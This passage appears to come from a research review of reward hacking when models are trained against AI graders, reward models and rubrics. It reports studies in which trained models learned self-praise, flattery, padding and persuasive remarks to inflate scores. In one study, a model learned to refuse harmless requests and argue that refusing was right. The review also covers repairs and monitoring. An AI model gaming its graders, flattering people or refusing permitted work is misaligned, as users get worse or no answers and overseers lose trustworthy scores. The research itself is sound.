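Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to follow instructions or answer medical questions. An AI grader scored its answers against rubrics, and a second AI grader added a bonus of 0.5 to any answer with a particular feature. Each run rewarded one feature: certain words, phrases that blessed the reader, praise for the model's own answer, or a particular format. Nobody told the model about the bonus.

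| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Training step when exploitation began | Odds ratio with good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical questions | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Following instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Following instructions | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
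| Following instructions | Blessings | Not found | Not reported |
| Medical questions | Format | Not found | Not reported |

The model found the weakness in six of the eight runs. A value above 1 in the last column means that the feature tended to appear in good answers early in training. The model generally began exploiting the weakness later when the feature was more common in bad answers, probably because training was discouraging those answers for other reasons.

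Wang and colleagues suspect that the model missed the other two weaknesses because it rarely produced those features on those tasks. Their explanation fits the selection formula, although they didn't test it by making the features more common. Knowing about the grader could help a model in these cases. In the hidden-objectives study, a model that had read about its grader's supposed errors exploited some that training had never rewarded.

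Exploiting the bonus also reduced the model's performance. On a medical test, the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for one trained without any bonus and 42.8 for the original model.

These results are strong evidence against premise 4 for AI graders with a consistent bias. Human raters are less consistent, and the reward model has to learn their biases from a limited number of choices. Still, training produced InstructGPT's excessive hedging, which fit the instructions given to its raters and would have annoyed most other people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed with simulated users that training can also find weaknesses that only a few people have.

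### Reward models can exaggerate raters' tastes

The calculations so far assume that a reward model copies raters faithfully. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models with raters on five features of AI-written text: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add one feature, then rewrite the results to remove it. Both versions had therefore been rewritten, and ideally differed only in that feature. People judged 100 pairs for each feature.

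Prolific workers from the United States and Britain judged every feature except vagueness. They had approval rates of at least 99% and had passed Prolific's assessment for AI tasks. Three people judged each pair. They could declare a tie and had to justify their choices. The researchers judged vagueness themselves because many of the questions required specialist knowledge of language technology.

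The same pairs then went to four reward models and to three general-purpose models acting as AI graders: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, people slightly disliked the features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a reward model favoured them (+0.36). Across all five features, the models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of cases.

| Feature | How often people chose the version with more of it | How often models chose it |
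|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% (reward models) |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% (reward models) |
| Structure | About the same as the reward models | 89.5% (reward models) |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | About 75–85% (AI graders) |

The difference in length preference is large enough that a model trained with these reward models would learn to pad, whereas training on human scores would make padding less common. The reward models were also close to neutral on jargon, which people clearly disliked. However, they favoured structure about as much as people did, and sycophancy no more than people did. Only the AI graders strongly favoured flattering answers.

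These workers' dislike of padding supports the skeptic, and it doesn't necessarily conflict with the lawyers' preference for longer documents in *JudgmentBench*. The extra text in these pairs was meant to add nothing useful, whereas a longer legal document may contain useful analysis. Having to justify each choice may also have made the workers more careful than usual.

The reward models' training data helps explain the gap. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer contained jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The worked example uses this figure, but it is a raw rate and doesn't measure the effect of jargon. Answers with jargon may also have been more accurate or detailed, and people mostly rejected jargon when little else differed. The data records which answer won but not why, so a reward model can learn to reward jargon because it often appeared in better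 answers.

The reward model used in training may therefore be easier to persuade than the raters it imitates. However, the Prolific workers weren't the people whose choices had trained these reward models, so some of the difference may come from differences between the two groups of raters.

### Persuading an AI grader

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 14 AI graders mathematics solutions that contained deliberate errors, with and without persuasive remarks. The remarks left the mathematics unchanged and used seven familiar techniques, including flattery, appeals to authority and appeals to pity.

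All 14 graders were susceptible to persuasion, and some gave wrong solutions scores up to 8% higher. GPT-4o was the most robust, raising scores by up to 4.2%. Appeals to consistency with the grader's earlier judgements had the largest effect, while appeals to pity usually failed. Warning the graders about persuasion helped only partly.

These effects are small, and the graders were already generous. One of them, Qwen 2.5 72B, gave the flawed solutions an average of 2.6 to 3.6 out of 5, depending on the test, before anyone tried to persuade it. But training can select for even a small advantage, particularly when all the answers in a group are wrong. The experiment also shows that some tactics for persuading the public also work on AI graders, in a task where a human marker who had the solution would probably ignore them.

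These were older models, but newer ones still have related problems. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine frontier models on 14 judging tasks, including detecting toxic language and AI-written text. All nine changed a substantial share of their verdicts under its stress tests. A model can't necessarily exploit these changes, since they might be random. But in the earlier study of citations, some AI judges consistently favoured longer answers.

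Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied what happens when a model trains against an LLM judge for a long time. They used gpt-oss-120b, a capable open model, as their standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to copy its scores, then trained other models to score highly with those judges.

Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. The models trained with them soon earned nearly perfect scores, but gpt-oss-120b eventually rated their answers lower and lower. Larger judges only delayed this. Giving a judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b improved its agreement with the standard but didn't prevent the problem, and neither did a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

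Other judges reasoned before giving a score. Models trained with these judges also earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the most successful model had learned to refuse harmless requests and add text to convince the judge that refusing was right. Adding rules against this behaviour to the instructions for gpt-oss-120b didn't help. On a separate test of creative writing, another judge, GPT-4.1, preferred this model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

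A person who had asked for a 350-word essay would notice at once that it was missing. The tactic therefore exploits a weakness that AI graders have and human raters don't. Scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster, which suggests that the models took a long time to find the tactic. Nobody had shown it to them, though they may have learned parts of it in pretraining.

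The experiment also shows that agreement with a good judge on ordinary answers is a poor test of a reward. The small judges that reasoned before scoring agreed with gpt-oss-120b about as well as those that scored immediately. The two groups differed greatly only when another model was trained to score highly with them.

### Meeting a rubric's wording but not its purpose

A rubric breaks a vague judgement into specific criteria, which should leave less room for charm. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

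reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all weights)

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. Suppose a medical rubric gives 4 points for telling the patient to seek urgent care and 2 points each for a clear layout, a definition of the condition and a disclaimer. An answer that gives only the urgent advice scores 4 out of 10, while one that meets only the other three criteria scores 6.

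*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways rubric rewards can fail. The AI grader may misapply a criterion, or it may apply every criterion correctly but the rubric omits something important.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models then checked the grading. At each checkpoint, the researchers counted how many of the criteria the grader had newly marked as satisfied were rejected by the whole panel.

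| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Stronger | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

Before training, the weak grader wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of scientific ones. Its errors were much more common among the newly credited criteria because training selected for those errors. A test on ordinary answers can therefore make a grader look much safer than it will be in use.

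Both graders made similar kinds of errors. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, assumed it had made a point it never stated, or accepted a related claim instead of the required one. An answer can benefit from all three errors by mentioning the right subjects without making the required points.

The second failure remained even with the stronger grader. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. The next table shows how the panel's scores without the rubrics changed on a seven-point scale.

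| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% to avoiding faults or getting facts right. Rubric writers can easily list the symptoms an answer should mention, but they can't list every false statement it might make. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. In the public experiments on political persuasion, some models similarly became less accurate when told to use more facts.

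Mahmoud and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the unequal weights caused the decline. Adding more penalties might not solve the problem, since GPT-5.4's deductions in *JudgmentBench* nearly cancelled out the credit it gave to better documents. The panel consisted of AI models, whose bias against long answers may differ from people's. It agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another, but that comparison didn't cover its overall preferences.

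### How well do repairs work?

One repair is to train reward models on counterexamples. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer had a certain feature, added the feature to the losing answer, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the winner. This lowered the average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no drop in scores on a general test of reward models.

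Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 percentage points. It fell by only 3.4 points for length. Disagreement rose by 4.7 points for structure and 3.8 for sycophancy, though with 100 pairs per feature these small changes could be due to chance. The reward models hadn't overvalued either feature to begin with, so training them to penalize it may have been an overcorrection. A developer therefore needs to know what people prefer before correcting for a bias.

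Developers can also subtract a fixed amount from the reward for answers that agree with a user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making such agreement more common. In the worked example, subtracting about 0.18 from the favoured style's reward would keep its share at 5%. Their analysis is theoretical, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a mistake, and a model might learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

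Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried ignoring a random 30–50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion then no longer raises the score every time, while an answer that is good in many ways still scores well. They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and checked the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much.

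When training used the full rubric, the score from Claude rose at first and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. Ignoring criteria at random raised the late-training scores from Claude by up to 3 points on a medical test and 7 on a scientific one. The scores still fell, but more slowly. On the scientific test, the largest model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points when training ignored about half of the criteria.

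The method works less well when several criteria in a rubric reward the same thing. If three criteria all reward a tidy layout and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three will be missing only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried leaving out similar criteria together, which improved the scores further. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead proposes fixing faults in the rubric before training begins, and the two approaches could work together.

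Developers can also watch for exploitation as it develops. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that searches training records for habits that spread as scores rise. Without information about which features earned a bonus, the agent detected exploitation in all six runs where it occurred and estimated when it began to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed half of the runs. A single answer that praises itself may look harmless until someone compares it with answers from earlier in training.
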